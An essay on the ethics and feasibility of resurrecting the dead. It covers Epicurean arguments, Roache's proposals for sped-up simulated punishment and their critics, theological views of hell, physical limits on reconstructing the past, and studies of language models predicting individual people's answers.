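Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, and his argument seems to imply that people who revive the dead have nobody to help. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad in themselves, and other things are good or bad for a person only if they cause such experiences. Being dead is not an experience and causes none, so it can't be bad for the person who is dead.

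His Roman follower Lucretius considered resurrection in *De Rerum Natura* (translated 1916). If time gathered up our matter after death, restored its present order and gave it life again, he wrote, this "would not concern us", because the chain of our awareness would have been broken. He argued that over all of past time our atoms have probably been in this arrangement before, yet we neither remember nor care about those earlier selves. That is a fair point against Fedorov's reassembled atoms, provided the reassembled people remember nothing. But a revived Marta would remember her first life, so the comparison with forgotten earlier selves doesn't settle whether her revival would concern her.

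Most opponents of Epicurus say that an event is bad for someone if it makes her life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been. They have trouble saying when a dead person is worse off. Some say before death, some say after it, and others say there is no such time. A defender of revival can avoid this puzzle. If Marta's first life contained 70 units more good than bad and her second would add 500, reviving her raises her lifetime total from 70 to 570, and she enjoys the increase while she is alive. McMahan's earlier *Death and the Value of Life* (1988) similarly considers whether continuing to live could be good even if death were not bad.

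This makes revival a benefit, but perhaps not a need. The encyclopedia discusses a man who decides to give away a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before he can hand it over. The intended recipient would have been far better off with the money, yet it seems odd to say that the stroke harmed the recipient. Some philosophers explain such cases by saying that missing a very unlikely good is no misfortune. If they are right, it was no misfortune for a person who died in 1877 not to be revived in 1900. But in a society that routinely revived everybody else, leaving her dead would look more like withholding treatment.

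Suffering-focused ethicists, who give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, add that reviving Marta could expose her to torment, while leaving her dead deprives nobody who can feel the loss. Re-running her life might also repeat its pains. Suppose revival leads to either a happy life or, with probability *p*, an equally long and intense period of torment, and that torment counts *k* times as heavily as happiness. Revival is then worth the risk only if *p* is below 1/(1 + *k*), which is just under 1% if *k* is 100. If no amount of happiness can outweigh torment, any risk of torment is too high.

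Cannell replies that very few people would rather not exist than suffer as they do, and that evolution selects against pessimists. The second point undermines the first, because evolution would have made us want to live whether or not life was worth living. Singer has a better reply. He argues that if it is bad to create a miserable being, it is hard to explain why it isn't good to create a happy one. The most demanding suffering-focused views also count against having children, since a child might suffer terribly and would have missed nothing by not being born. Some defenders of these views accept that conclusion.

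Revival is easier to justify than birth in one way, because Marta may have wanted to live again, and no unconceived child ever wanted to live. But it is also riskier, because an ordinary person's suffering ends at death and a program's might not. The risk seems more important to me while nobody knows how safe the revived would be, because the worst outcome has no natural limit. Newly designed digital people would face the same risk, though, so an opponent of resurrection can't easily combine this argument with the one about replacement, which assumes that creating happy people is worth a great deal.

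### Finished lives and the judgment of the dead

Some objections concern what death means and apply even if the resurrected would be well off. In Lucretius's poem, Nature tells people whose lives have been pleasant to leave like guests who have eaten well. She is harsher with an old man who complains about dying, and orders him to "make room for sons". Lucretius agrees with her and adds that everyone has life only on loan. A humanist can accept this without religion. On this view, a life is a whole with an ending, and a second life of indefinite length would turn the first into a short prologue, even if the second never became boring.

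The speech is persuasive about a man of ninety-five, but much less so about a girl who starved at four, since she had barely begun to live. Revival might also improve a life's shape. The philosopher David Velleman holds that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, and a composer who died halfway through an opera could come back and finish it. Revival is harder to defend for a firefighter who died saving a family. His courage was real, because he expected to lose everything, but if he wakes to an endless life, he gave up much less than everybody thought.

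Shaw (2009), in *Cryoethics*, considers the complaints that revival is unnatural, that it goes against God's will and that people should simply accept death. He replies that the same complaints would apply to saving heart-attack patients. This reply works well for cryonics, whose patients were never really dead if the procedure succeeds, but less well for someone rebuilt from letters after a cremation. The Stanford encyclopedia distinguishes reviving something that has kept its capacity for life from restoring life to something that has lost it, and a believer could accept the first as medicine while reserving the second for God. Other believers would not draw this line, and Metacannon's *Cryonics and Transhumanism Are Hope for Life* (2018) answers a religious critic by appealing to Christ's command to raise the dead and to theosis, the old Christian doctrine that human beings may come to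 share in God's nature.

Another objection is that the revivers may have no right to judge the dead. *Very accurate ancestor simulation practicality and ethics*, an essay in favour of resurrection, rejects eternal torture but predicts that the revivers will reform people like Hitler by giving them a working conscience and strong empathy, and release them once they truly regret what they did. It argues that the revivers should judge both the dead and themselves by the correct morality, once that has been worked out. Many religious people think that this judgment belongs to God. A secular critic can say that later generations have no authority over people who never lived under their laws, and may know too little about the circumstances. The essay also predicts that future people will condemn much of what we do now, such as eating meat, so Marta might be accused too.

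Revivers could reply that they don't have to judge anybody, just as a hospital treats a burglar without asking whether he deserves it. But they would still have to decide whether a murderer should live next door to the people he killed. To keep them apart, the revivers would need to find out what he did, even if they never judged what he deserved for it.

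## The case for punishment in simulated worlds, and its critics

Retributivists think someone should decide what punishment a murderer deserves and make sure he receives it. Death has always limited how much punishment anyone could receive. In 2013 the philosopher Rebecca Roache, then at Oxford, asked whether technology might remove that limit. She later told the magazine *Aeon* that some crimes call for a very long punishment but "a lot of people seem to get out of that punishment by dying" (quoted in Neatorama, *Technology Could Make Star Trek Real by Making Prison Life Hell on Earth*, 2014).

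### Roache's thousand-year sentence

Roache wrote *Enhanced punishment* on the day a British court sentenced the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old who had died after months of starvation and abuse. Both received life sentences with a minimum of thirty years, which Roache called "almost laughably inadequate". She assumed that retribution was appropriate in such a case, and described four ways to make a sentence harsher without, she hoped, making it inhumane. Prisons could extend offenders' lives so that a life sentence lasted for centuries. They could arrange the surroundings so that time seemed to drag. They could use robot guards, since human guards have to keep prisoners fairly content for their own safety. Or they could upload an offender's mind and run it much faster than a brain.

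For uploaded minds, she used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of a millionfold speed-up. At that rate, a prisoner could serve a thousand years in under nine hours, spend a few more subjective centuries in rehabilitation and be released the same day.

Even a much smaller speed-up would make a sentence far longer for the person serving it than it is on the calendar. A mind running 1,000 times as fast as a brain would live through 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years, in one calendar day.

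| Calendar time | Subjective time at 1,000 times | Subjective time at 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| One week | 19 years | 19,000 years |
| One year | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

At 1,000 times normal speed, the thirty-year minimum would take eleven days. If a court took six months to overturn a wrongful conviction, the prisoner would have served 500 years, unless the authorities paused the program during the appeal. An inspector who came every morning would arrive once every 2.7 years of the prisoner's life. If the authorities forgot about someone over a long weekend, he would serve an extra eight years.

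Many readers took Roache to be recommending all this. She replied in *The future of punishment*, in March 2014, that she endorsed none of the methods and was not a pure retributivist, and she admitted to a commenter that her first post had been far more emotional than her usual work. Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, thought this was an evasion. He complained that Oxford ethicists invent something terrible, give the arguments for doing it and hardly any against, and then say they were only exploring the idea. His complaint is mostly fair to the 2013 post, although Roache conceded there that people could dispute what counts as humane, and she doubted that uploading would ever be usable as a punishment.

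Roache later explained that she had noticed a problem for retributivists. They want punishments to be proportional to crimes, but the law forbids inhumane punishments, so people who torture a child will always receive a punishment milder than their crime. If technology could make sentences more severe without making them inhumane, a pure retributivist would apparently have to welcome it. Roache said she was not interested in increasing severity herself, but suspected that somebody would eventually argue for it.

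### How much punishment is proportional

In *More cyborg justice*, Roache supports the claim that thirty years is too little by asking whether people would choose the killers' prison term or Daniel's last months. She expects nobody to choose Daniel's. If a long, mild deprivation could make up for a short and terrible one, she argues, people should be roughly evenly divided. But the test shows only that thirty years is not enough. People might well hesitate if the alternative were ten thousand years in a cell, and a sped-up mind could serve that sentence in much less real time.

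The commenter David Wallace objected that making prisoners suffer more does not require new technology. Britain could use whips and racks, he argued, but refuses because it thinks they are wrong, even for people who did worse to their victims, so it has already given up on matching the suffering of the crime. Roache answered that there might be a gap between the harshest punishment now in use and the point where punishment becomes inhumane, and that new methods might fall within it.

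In Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, Luke Davies argued that both of the punishments Roache discussed would be torture. If a drug sped up only a prisoner's thoughts, the world would seem almost to stop, leaving him alone with his mind. An uploaded prisoner could avoid this because his simulated world could run as fast as he did, but Davies thought that a thousand years of simulated labour would still do severe psychological damage. Anders Sandberg, who was working with Roache on a paper about punishment, replied that people adapt to bad conditions better than we expect. But he thought that rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from others were better reasons for punishing, and neither requires extra suffering.

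Another commenter, Owen Schaefer, pointed out that a longer life in prison might not be a punishment. Most people on death row would rather have a life sentence, which suggests they think life in prison is better than death. This matters even more for the dead, because a murderer revived into a decent prison gets extra years that his victims never had, and if those years are worth living, revival benefits him. His revivers could leave him worse off than if he had stayed dead only by making his new life not worth living. Roache rejects doing that to living prisoners, because she thinks the law should not copy the treatment that made Daniel's life not worth living. Anyone who accepts her limit can imprison a revived murderer to protect other people, but can't make his revival a harm to him overall.

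Proportionality also counts against making any punishment endless. In the same *Aeon* interview, quoted in Gawker's *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"*, Roache suggested that Hitler could serve one life term for every person killed in the Second World War. With 70 million dead and thirty years for each, the sentence would be 2.1 billion years. A program running a million times as fast as a brain would finish it in 2,100 calendar years, after which it would be unjust for the operators to continue. Roache thought that deliberately trying to destroy the planet and all future generations might be a "supercrime" that deserved an eternal sentence. Even that seems doubtful, unless the criminal prevented an infinite number of people from living.

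The law may offer less protection than the philosophy. *Virtual Reality as Punishment* (Moncada, 2020) considers how American courts would apply the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments to prisoners in virtual environments. The Supreme Court forbids "grossly disproportionate" prison terms, but it upheld a term of twenty-five years to life for a man who stole three golf clubs. It also looks to "evolving standards of decency", which depend largely on what the public and legislatures accept. Moncada expects the courts to allow a virtual copy of an ordinary cell, or even of solitary confinement. A harder case is a prisoner who sits safely in her cell while a headset shows her that she is in a cramped box. Moncada asks how much pain this causes, since her body is not cramped. An upload has no other body sitting in comfort, so if it is conscious, its pain is as real as anyone's.

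Once a simulated prison exists, governments may use it for more than the worst offenders. Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013), written by a supporter of life extension, warns that states soon apply the methods they develop for the worst criminals to everyone who lacks the money or influence to escape them.

### Endless punishment for offences against God

Christian theologians had a reason for endless punishment that doesn't depend on how many people a sinner hurt. In the eleventh century, Anselm argued in *Cur Deus Homo* that a sinner must make amends in proportion to his guilt, and that even a single glance in a direction God has forbidden is a serious sin because it opposes God's will. His pupil Boso expects one moment of repentance to cancel the glance, and Anselm tells him that he hasn't yet understood the weight of sin.

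The American preacher Jonathan Edwards turned this into something close to a proof. Edwards, in *The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners*, reasons as follows:

1. A crime is worse the stronger the obligation it violates.
2. Our obligation to love, honour and obey someone is proportional to how lovely, honourable and authoritative they are.
3. God is infinitely lovely, honourable and authoritative, so our obligation to God is infinite.
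4. Any sin against God is therefore infinitely bad and deserves infinite punishment.

He compares a sin to a shape of infinite length. If it has any breadth at all, however small, its size is infinite.

Most modern readers will probably object to the second step. A court that gave a harsher sentence for hitting a duke than for hitting a cleaner would seem corrupt. Edwards could answer that God differs from us by more than rank, since we depend on God for everything. The argument also makes it hard to distinguish between sins, because it implies that a child's lie and a massacre are both infinitely bad. Thomas Aquinas had avoided this problem in *The Summa Theologica* (Benziger edition, 1947) by holding that only sins that turn a person away from God altogether deserve endless punishment, and that lesser sins deserve punishment for a limited time.

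Aquinas explains the endlessness of the punishment differently. He argues that some sins destroy the love that connects a person to God, much as an injury can destroy an eye, and that only God can repair the damage. The punishment lasts as long as the damage does. To the objection that a short sin can't deserve an eternal penalty, he replies that no court matches the length of a sentence to the time the crime took. A murderer may lose his freedom for life for a crime that took a moment. Aquinas also cites Pope Gregory the Great, who thought that the wicked would go on sinning forever if they could.

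Even if a believer accepts all this and has the computers, it doesn't follow that people should build the hell. Aquinas divides its punishment into the pain of loss, which is being without God, and the pain of sense, which covers all other suffering. He considers only the loss infinite. Engineers could inflict the pain of sense, but they have no way of taking God from anyone. A revived sinner might also repent, and on Aquinas's account a repentant person may still owe some penance but no longer owes endless punishment. To keep him liable to endless punishment, the operators would have to stop him from repenting, and they would then be causing the condition for which they were punishing him.

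Edwards's argument raises different problems for the operators. He takes a verse in the first book of Samuel to mean that human judges inflict only finite punishments. A computer will run for a finite time, so any sentence served on it will fall short of the infinite punishment he thought sin deserves. Edwards also thought that everyone has sinned enough to be damned, so by his reasoning the operators deserve the same punishment as the people in their simulated hell.

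Aquinas says that this kind of justice is not a human task. Paths of Love's *The Purposes of Punishment according to Thomas Aquinas* collects passages in which he treats punishment in this life mainly as medicine for sin and writes that "retribution is reserved for the divine judgment." A believer could reply that God often acts through people. Fedorov thought that God would raise the dead through human work, so perhaps God would judge them the same way. Christian thinkers have also long allowed rulers to execute dangerous criminals, but they did so to keep the peace, and a dead murderer is not a threat unless someone revives him. If God has already judged him, a simulated hell would either punish him a second time or, if the simulated person is not really him, punish someone else.

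Other Christians disagree about hell itself. Annihilationists think that God finally destroys the wicked instead of keeping them alive in pain. Aquinas rejected this because he thought justice required the punishment to continue, but in a note to *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of another of his works, the translator doubts that philosophy alone can prove this. It may show only that the sinner never reaches God, and leave open whether he goes on existing. For an annihilationist, a reviver who brought a destroyed sinner back to suffer would undo God's sentence. Universalists, who believe that God eventually saves everyone, could accept a painful simulated world that reformed people and then released them, but not one they could never leave.

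Some Christians say that hell is chosen, because the people in it prefer life without God and could leave if they wanted to. Revivers could build something like this by giving unrepentant people a place of their own and letting them leave whenever they wanted. The place would not need any torment, but if people couldn't leave, it would no longer be the hell these Christians describe.

### Deterrence by a hell that nobody is in

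A hell might also deter crime. Aquinas calls eternal punishments medicine for people who avoid sin because they think about those punishments. But only the thought of hell deters people, and they can have that thought whether or not a hell exists.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished between the apparent and real value of a punishment in manuscripts from the 1770s, which appeared in English in 1830 as *The Rationale of Punishment*. The apparent value is how bad the punishment looks to someone tempted to commit a crime, and the real value is how bad it is for the person who undergoes it. Only the apparent punishment deters. The real punishment is a harm, because the offender's welfare counts as much as anybody else's. Bentham wrote that if hanging a dummy frightened people just as well, it would be folly or cruelty to hang a man.

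By this standard, the ideal deterrent hell has no real inmates. A government could broadcast scenes from it using characters that have no minds, and this would deter people just as well without making anyone suffer. But the secret might come out, and officials might then want to punish some real people to keep the threat believable. A government that lied to its citizens about this for generations would also be dangerous in other ways. These are reasons to distrust the whole scheme, but they give little reason to put real people in the hell. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, some societies run simulated hells partly to keep the living in line. Bentham would have asked them to show that fake inmates would not be enough.

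Deterrence gives even less reason to punish people who are already dead. A man who committed murder in 1850 could not have feared a machine that nobody had imagined, and putting him in it in 2400 can't change what he did. His punishment could deter only people alive in 2400, and a faked punishment could deter them just as well. In The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment*, Roache says that people might take revenge themselves if they didn't see the state punishing criminals. This worry also gives little reason to punish the dead, because nobody in 2400 is likely to seek revenge on a murderer from 1850.

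### Desert without any benefit

If a hell has no useful effects, it can be justified only if the people in it deserve to suffer. The Secular Frontier's *Retributivism, Punishment, and Moral Value* tests this justification with a thought experiment in which an official must connect each of the worst offenders, permanently and alone, to either a virtual paradise or a virtual wasteland. Everyone else believes that they all go to the wasteland, so the choice doesn't affect deterrence. The essay's author used to prefer the wasteland, because the idea of a child-killer delighted with his luck is revolting, but now thinks that the killer's character stops mattering once he can never affect anyone again, and that the official is only choosing whether one person will feel good or bad.

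A retributivist can reply that the killer's delight is bad even if nobody ever meets him. Many people will agree, but much of their objection seems to be to rewarding him. A plain and decent virtual town would neither reward nor torment him. To defend the wasteland over the town, a retributivist has to say that the killer's suffering is good in itself.

In defence of desert, Roache argues that a society that cared only about preventing crime might frame innocent people, or imprison abused children who carry a gene linked to later violence. These examples are convincing, but they show only that desert limits whom we may punish. The case for a hell needs the stronger claim that we must make guilty people suffer even when nobody gains. Rooney, a philosopher and Dominican friar who defends retributivism, describes its basic idea as the view that desert is both necessary and sufficient for punishment,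 but Roache's examples support only the claim that it is necessary.

Many retributivists also deny that suffering is the purpose of punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* notes that some theorists think it a distortion to say that punishment aims at pain as such, and Roache mentions theories on which its purpose is to express condemnation. Those theories seem to give little reason for an endless sentence, since a prisoner who hasn't understood the condemnation after a thousand years is unlikely to understand it after two thousand. Roache also imagines a drug that would make offenders feel intense remorse and empathy for their victims, which would be painful enough to satisfy a retributivist but much shorter than a prison term. One could object that remorse from a drug isn't the offender's own, but if a retributivist would accept it, a long simulated sentence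 inflicts far more punishment than justice requires.

### Whether a copy can be punished for the original's crime

Roache saw that uploading might not move the offender into the computer. If the scan destroys his brain, the state may have killed him, and she opposes the death penalty. If it leaves his brain intact, he may sit unharmed in his cell while a copy serves the thousand years. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy is the same person, and this uncertainty matters more for punishment than for rescue. Revivers who mistake a stranger for Marta have at worst given a good life to somebody new, but if they mistake a stranger for the murderer, they are tormenting an innocent person. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt that they have the right defendant, and 90% confidence that copies are the originals would not meet that standard.

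Copying also makes it hard to say how much punishment is enough. Suppose the operators run three copies of a man who deserves thirty years. If each copy serves the full term, one crime has led to ninety years of suffering. If the copies serve ten years each, nobody serves the sentence the court considered just. A retributivist might say that all three are guilty because all three remember choosing the crime. But then the operators can create as much deserved suffering as they like by running more copies, without anyone committing another offence.

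Long sentences raise the same doubt even without copying. In the *Aeon* interview, Roache describes the view that a body living for a thousand years would contain a succession of different people, so a prisoner aged 940 might not be the person who committed the crime at 40. If his mind ran 1,000 times faster than normal, those 900 years would pass in less than eleven months of real time.

If someone died long ago, the revivers may not know what that person did. A mind rebuilt from records will fit the records, including the false ones. If a village wrongly blamed a man for a murder in 1850 and its accusations are most of what survives about him, the revivers could build someone who remembers committing it. He might confess sincerely, but his confession would not be evidence of the original man's guilt, because the revivers would have created the memory from the accusations.

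## Whether a dead person can be rebuilt from surviving traces

As with the man whose village wrongly blamed him for a murder, the revivers of anyone whose brain is gone know only what people wrote, recorded and remembered, and they have to infer the rest. Some supporters of resurrection hope to recover the missing information through physics, because the laws of nature seem never to destroy information.

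### Why physics doesn't give the past back

Suppose somebody burns the only copy of a letter Marta wrote. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a very similar case in *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*. He thinks no technology anyone can seriously envision would recover the words. But the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the ash, smoke, heat and light would determine what the letter said. He therefore can't rule out that a civilisation in the very far future could work out the text, or even the past states of Marta's brain.

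Quantum theory has a similar result. According to *Experimental test of quantum no-hiding theorem* (2010), quantum information that disappears from one system must be somewhere in the rest of the universe. In *Is “Information” Eternally Conserved?*, the science writer John Horgan suspects that physicists believe in the conservation of information out of existential angst. He may be right about their motives, but the principle could still be true.

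Supporters of quantum archaeology hope to use this information. One version, which Turchin and Chernyakov describe, relies on quantum particles carrying information backwards in time, though they concede that quantum mechanics as physicists now understand it doesn't let anyone send a meaningful message this way. Another version would compute the past from measurements of the present state of the world. This breaks no known law of physics, but the revivers would need to obtain those measurements.

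Most of the data has left the Earth. The physicist Charles Bennett (2009), in *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past*, argues that some information is lost "not from the universe but from the world", meaning the Earth. Each square metre of the Earth's surface radiates about 10³⁰ bits a year into space as heat. Newly formed rock can preserve about 10²² bits per square metre per year, or one bit for every hundred million that leave. Marta's revivers would have to travel faster than light to catch up with the heat from her cremation. Aaronson mentions that somebody could surround the Earth with perfect mirrors before the heat escapes, but Bennett points out that reflecting back enough heat to reconstruct any particular event would badly overheat the planet.

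Ordinary images are easier to recover than the details of a brain. An old television broadcast might bounce off something distant and return, and Turchin and Chernyakov suggest that black holes could act as mirrors, because some light can travel around them. But this light would have come from Marta's roof and garden, so it would not show her synapses.

Collecting most of the data would not be enough, because chaotic processes spread each detail of the past over many details of the present. Suppose *N* bits about the past are unknown, chaos mixes them thoroughly, and somebody then measures *M* bits of the result. Each measurement halves the number of possible pasts, but Aaronson argues that the measurements reveal almost nothing about any particular past bit until *M* is nearly as large as *N*. With 1,000 unknown bits and 990 measurements, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pasts remain possible. If Marta turned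 either left or right one morning, she turns left in about half of them, and even a faster computer could not tell the revivers which way she went.

Even simple systems can be extremely sensitive to small disturbances. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023) considers three bodies moving under one another's gravity. In some of these systems, a disturbance of one Planck length, far smaller than any particle, would grow to the size of the whole system within roughly the age of the universe.

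The facts most likely to survive are those with many copies. Ancient Greeks knew Sappho's poems well, but people later stopped teaching her dialect and threw the manuscripts away. After a Chinese emperor burned the Confucian classics, scholars who had memorised them reconstructed many. Bennett notes that only fragments of the Indian Carvaka school's philosophy remain, in the writings of its opponents. Similarly, many records would show where Marta taught and how her voice sounded, but a thought she never acted on may have left no readable trace outside her head.

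### How much of a person the records hold

The revivers are therefore left with ordinary records, and it is possible to estimate how these compare in size with a brain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, calculated how much storage a full list of a brain's synapses would need. His simplest version records only which neurons connect and at which terminals, and takes 14 bytes per synapse. He multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses on each, and halves the result because every synapse joins two neurons. For 86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, this gives

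14 × ½ × 86,000,000,000 × 1,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

or about 600,000 gigabytes. Other assumptions about the number of neurons and the detail required give anything from 210,000 gigabytes to 95 million.

Marta's messages are tiny by comparison. English text carries between 1.0 and 1.5 bits per letter, according to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*, because much of it is predictable. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives a rate for speech of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. It also cites Zheng and Meister's estimate that all of a person's behaviour amounts to only about 10 bits per second, though other researchers dispute that figure. The table applies these rates to Marta, assuming she lived to eighty.

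| What the figure covers | Assumptions | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages | 500 words a day for 20 years | 0.003 GB |
| Everything she ever said | 2 hours of speech a day | 1 GB |
| Everything she ever did | 16 waking hours a day at 10 bits per second | 2 GB |
| List of her synapses | 1,000 per neuron | 600,000 GB |

The list of synapses is about 200 million times as large as the messages. Even a perfect record of everything Marta ever did would be about 300,000 times too small to specify that list.

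Marta's records therefore can't identify her exact wiring diagram, but revivers may not need it. Synapses change throughout life without turning anyone into somebody else, and many slightly different brains would presumably have her memories and character. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts the storage capacity of a human brain at 10¹¹ to 10¹² bits, or 12.5 to 125 gigabytes. On that estimate, the brain holds only six to sixty times as much information as a complete record of her behaviour.

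Much of what Marta knew was also common knowledge. The same source estimates that knowing a foreign language takes about four million bits. If she spoke French, her revivers could get most of those bits from any French speaker and would need her records only for her accent and her mistakes. English text is predictable enough to compress from 4.7 bits per letter to about 1.3, and a good general model of human minds might shrink the description of a person in the same way.

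A general model is best at predicting what Marta had in common with other people. If describing what was unique to her takes *P* bits, and her records supply *R* of them, her revivers have to guess the other *P* − *R*. Nobody knows *P*, and *R* is smaller than the size of her files suggests, because they contain a lot of repetition. Turchin and Chernyakov expect someone who thoroughly records their own life to fill tens of terabytes, but a year of video of Marta marking homework would add little to the first week, and an afternoon from her childhood that she never mentioned might not appear at all.

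### What a simulated history can add

Turchin hopes to fill the gap with his resurrectional simulation, which would infer Marta's mind from the history that produced it. The AI would first choose a date for the simulation to start. Turchin suggests the appearance of writing, around 3000 BC, or the beginning of the twentieth century, when records become much richer. The AI would collect every document, video and brain scan it can find, along with DNA from marked graves, old furniture and even soil. Turchin and Chernyakov think the collecting should begin early, because much of this evidence is decaying.

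The AI then has to simulate history forward and make it match the records. Suppose the records contain 100 yes-or-no facts about Marta's town, and an unguided simulation gets each one right half the time. Only one complete run in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, would get them all right. The AI could save its progress after each correct fact and repeat only the stretch since the last save, which would take about 200 short runs. Or it could intervene, for example by giving the simulated Homer the idea for the *Iliad*, but then his mind would have been shaped by an outside influence that the real Homer never had. Turchin also suggests running the simulation backwards from the known outcomes.

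Whichever method the AI uses, it finds a history that fits the records, but many different histories would fit them. Turchin doubts we will ever know whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father, or whether "that girl" really had a crush on you. The AI would have to choose an answer to each such question, and the people in the simulation would remember its answers. It would randomly generate the people who left almost no trace, or use characters without minds in their place.

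After the run, the AI moves the minds it has saved into the afterlife. Turchin thinks this plan needs enormous computing power but only a mildly superintelligent AI, which he considers easier to build and safer than a very clever one.

Simulating Marta's life would produce a more consistent person than adjusting a general model until it talks like her. The simulated woman would have learned to teach by teaching, and her memories of her husband would match his memories of her. But her life could be consistent and still differ from the one Marta lived. Turchin and Chernyakov expect good results mainly for people who lived shortly before the AI and left large digital footprints, and they think the method wouldn't work for people who lived before some date. Marta probably lived recently enough, but the girl who starved in 1877 probably didn't.

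### Almond's generator and the trade between universes

Paul Almond's random generator needs no evidence about the dead person, but it produces the right mind in only a tiny share of branches. Turchin puts the chance of exactly matching a mind of 10¹⁵ bytes at 2 to the power −10¹⁵, but this treats bytes as bits. A byte has eight bits, so the exponent should be −8 × 10¹⁵, which makes the chance about one in a number with 2.4 quadrillion digits.

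He explains the problem with a simpler case in which only a name has to be recovered. Bob's friend John Smith has died, and Bob remembers only "John S." John wants a John Smith to exist again, but Bob would be content with any John S.

| What Bob's generator uses | Example of a result | Share of results that are John Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | jYY2№@11 | less than 10⁻³⁰ |
| Random human names | Maria Stuart | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
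| Bob's memory that it was Smith or Simpson | John Simpson | ½ |

A general model of the human mind rules out most garbage results when rebuilding a whole person, as the list of human names does in this example. Bob's memories then narrow the choice to two names, John Smith and John Simpson. Half the branches still get John Simpson, so John Smith's measure has fallen by half. In a real case, gigabytes of detail would be missing, and the measure would fall to almost nothing. Some writers regard a fall that large as equivalent to death.

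Random filling also produces near misses, such as "Smiht". A scan of *n* bits has *n* versions with one wrong bit and about *n*²/2 versions with two. One wrong bit in eight quadrillion would surely do no harm, but versions with enough errors to matter vastly outnumber the good ones, and Turchin worries that most of them would suffer. The commenter MakoYass added that real traits depend on one another. If the generator chose them separately, most of its people would have skills they had never practised and personalities that didn't fit their experiences. To avoid this, Turchin proposes randomizing the simulated life instead of the finished mind. For example, the AI would choose the surname Simpson when John is born, and he would grow up with it.

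To restore the lost measure, Turchin proposes a trade between universes. A second universe could be the same except that Bob's dead friend was called John Simpson. Each Bob uses a quantum coin to choose between the names. Each universe then contains half a measure of Smith and half a measure of Simpson, so the two together contain one of each, as they did before the deaths. The Bobs can't communicate, but each creates somebody else's friend because he expects Bobs elsewhere to create his, an arrangement known as acausal trade.

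The numbers balance only if each Bob's coin has the right odds. Suppose that in ten such universes the friend was Smith nine times and Simpson once. Ten fair coins would produce, on average, five Smiths and five Simpsons, so the Smiths would lose almost half their measure and the Simpson would gain four extra copies. The Bobs would need a coin weighted nine to one, so they would have to know how common each kind of person is across all the universes. For whole minds, this would be close to knowing every possible human history. Some Bobs might also not bother to take part, though Turchin thinks richer participants could make up for them by creating more minds.

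Even a perfectly balanced trade would give Bob no new information about his friend. If the coin flip results in Simpson, Bob meets a man who remembers a Bob who always called him Simpson. If there are no other universes, Bob has an imperfect copy and nobody has recovered John Smith. Turchin therefore still recommends collecting personal data, which reduces how much has to be guessed.

### Tipler's Omega Point

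Frank Tipler's plan avoids guessing by simulating every possible human history. In *The Physics of Immortality*, he supposed that the universe would eventually stop expanding and collapse, and that an intelligence called Omega could use the energy of the collapse to perform a practically infinite number of computations. Omega's simulations would include Marta, even if every trace of her had disappeared.

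Turchin and Chernyakov cite Tipler's upper limit on the number of possible humans, a number with roughly 10⁷⁰ digits. *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations so far. Omega could run that many people only if the collapse supplied far more computation than this.

In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. They call the cause dark energy. If its density stays the same, the universe will not collapse, and very distant galaxies will stay permanently out of reach. Aaronson reports that, given this assumption and a principle about how much information a region can hold, no computation in our universe could ever use more than about 10¹²² quantum bits. That would be plenty to simulate Marta, but far too little to list everyone she might have been. Nobody knows for certain how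 the universe will end, so the Omega Point isn't strictly impossible, but the evidence is now against the cosmology it requires.

### How well language models imitate living people

Nobody can yet test these schemes on the dead, but researchers can use living people to test a weaker claim, that a machine with enough information about someone can predict what that person would say.

The best-known attempt is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, later revised). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. A language model used some of this material to predict answers it had not been given, mostly about politics, religion and family. The participants answered again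 two weeks later, which showed how consistent their answers were.

| Basis for the prediction | Agreement with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the group | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
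| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Together, the interview and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between how well demographics predict a person's answers and how consistently the person repeats them. An earlier version of the study became known for a score of 85%, which is the model's rate of agreement with the person's answers divided by the person's rate of agreement with their own. The new score is 92%, but demographic facts alone score 76%, so even a stereotype can look like a fairly good copy on this measure.

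When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of the interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This supports the idea that a model with a lot of information about people in general needs only a little about a particular person to predict that person fairly well. It may also mean that the model could make little use of the rest of the interview. In the economic games, the extra information didn't help at all. The model predicted people's choices no better than the group average did, and its predictions were more selfishly rational than the choices people made.

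Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a more discouraging result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave language models people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared these "digital twins" with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. On a scale where random answers scored 0.629, the twins scored 0.748 and models given only demographic facts scored 0.746. The twins were better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but their average correlation with people's real answers was only about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the models given only demographics.

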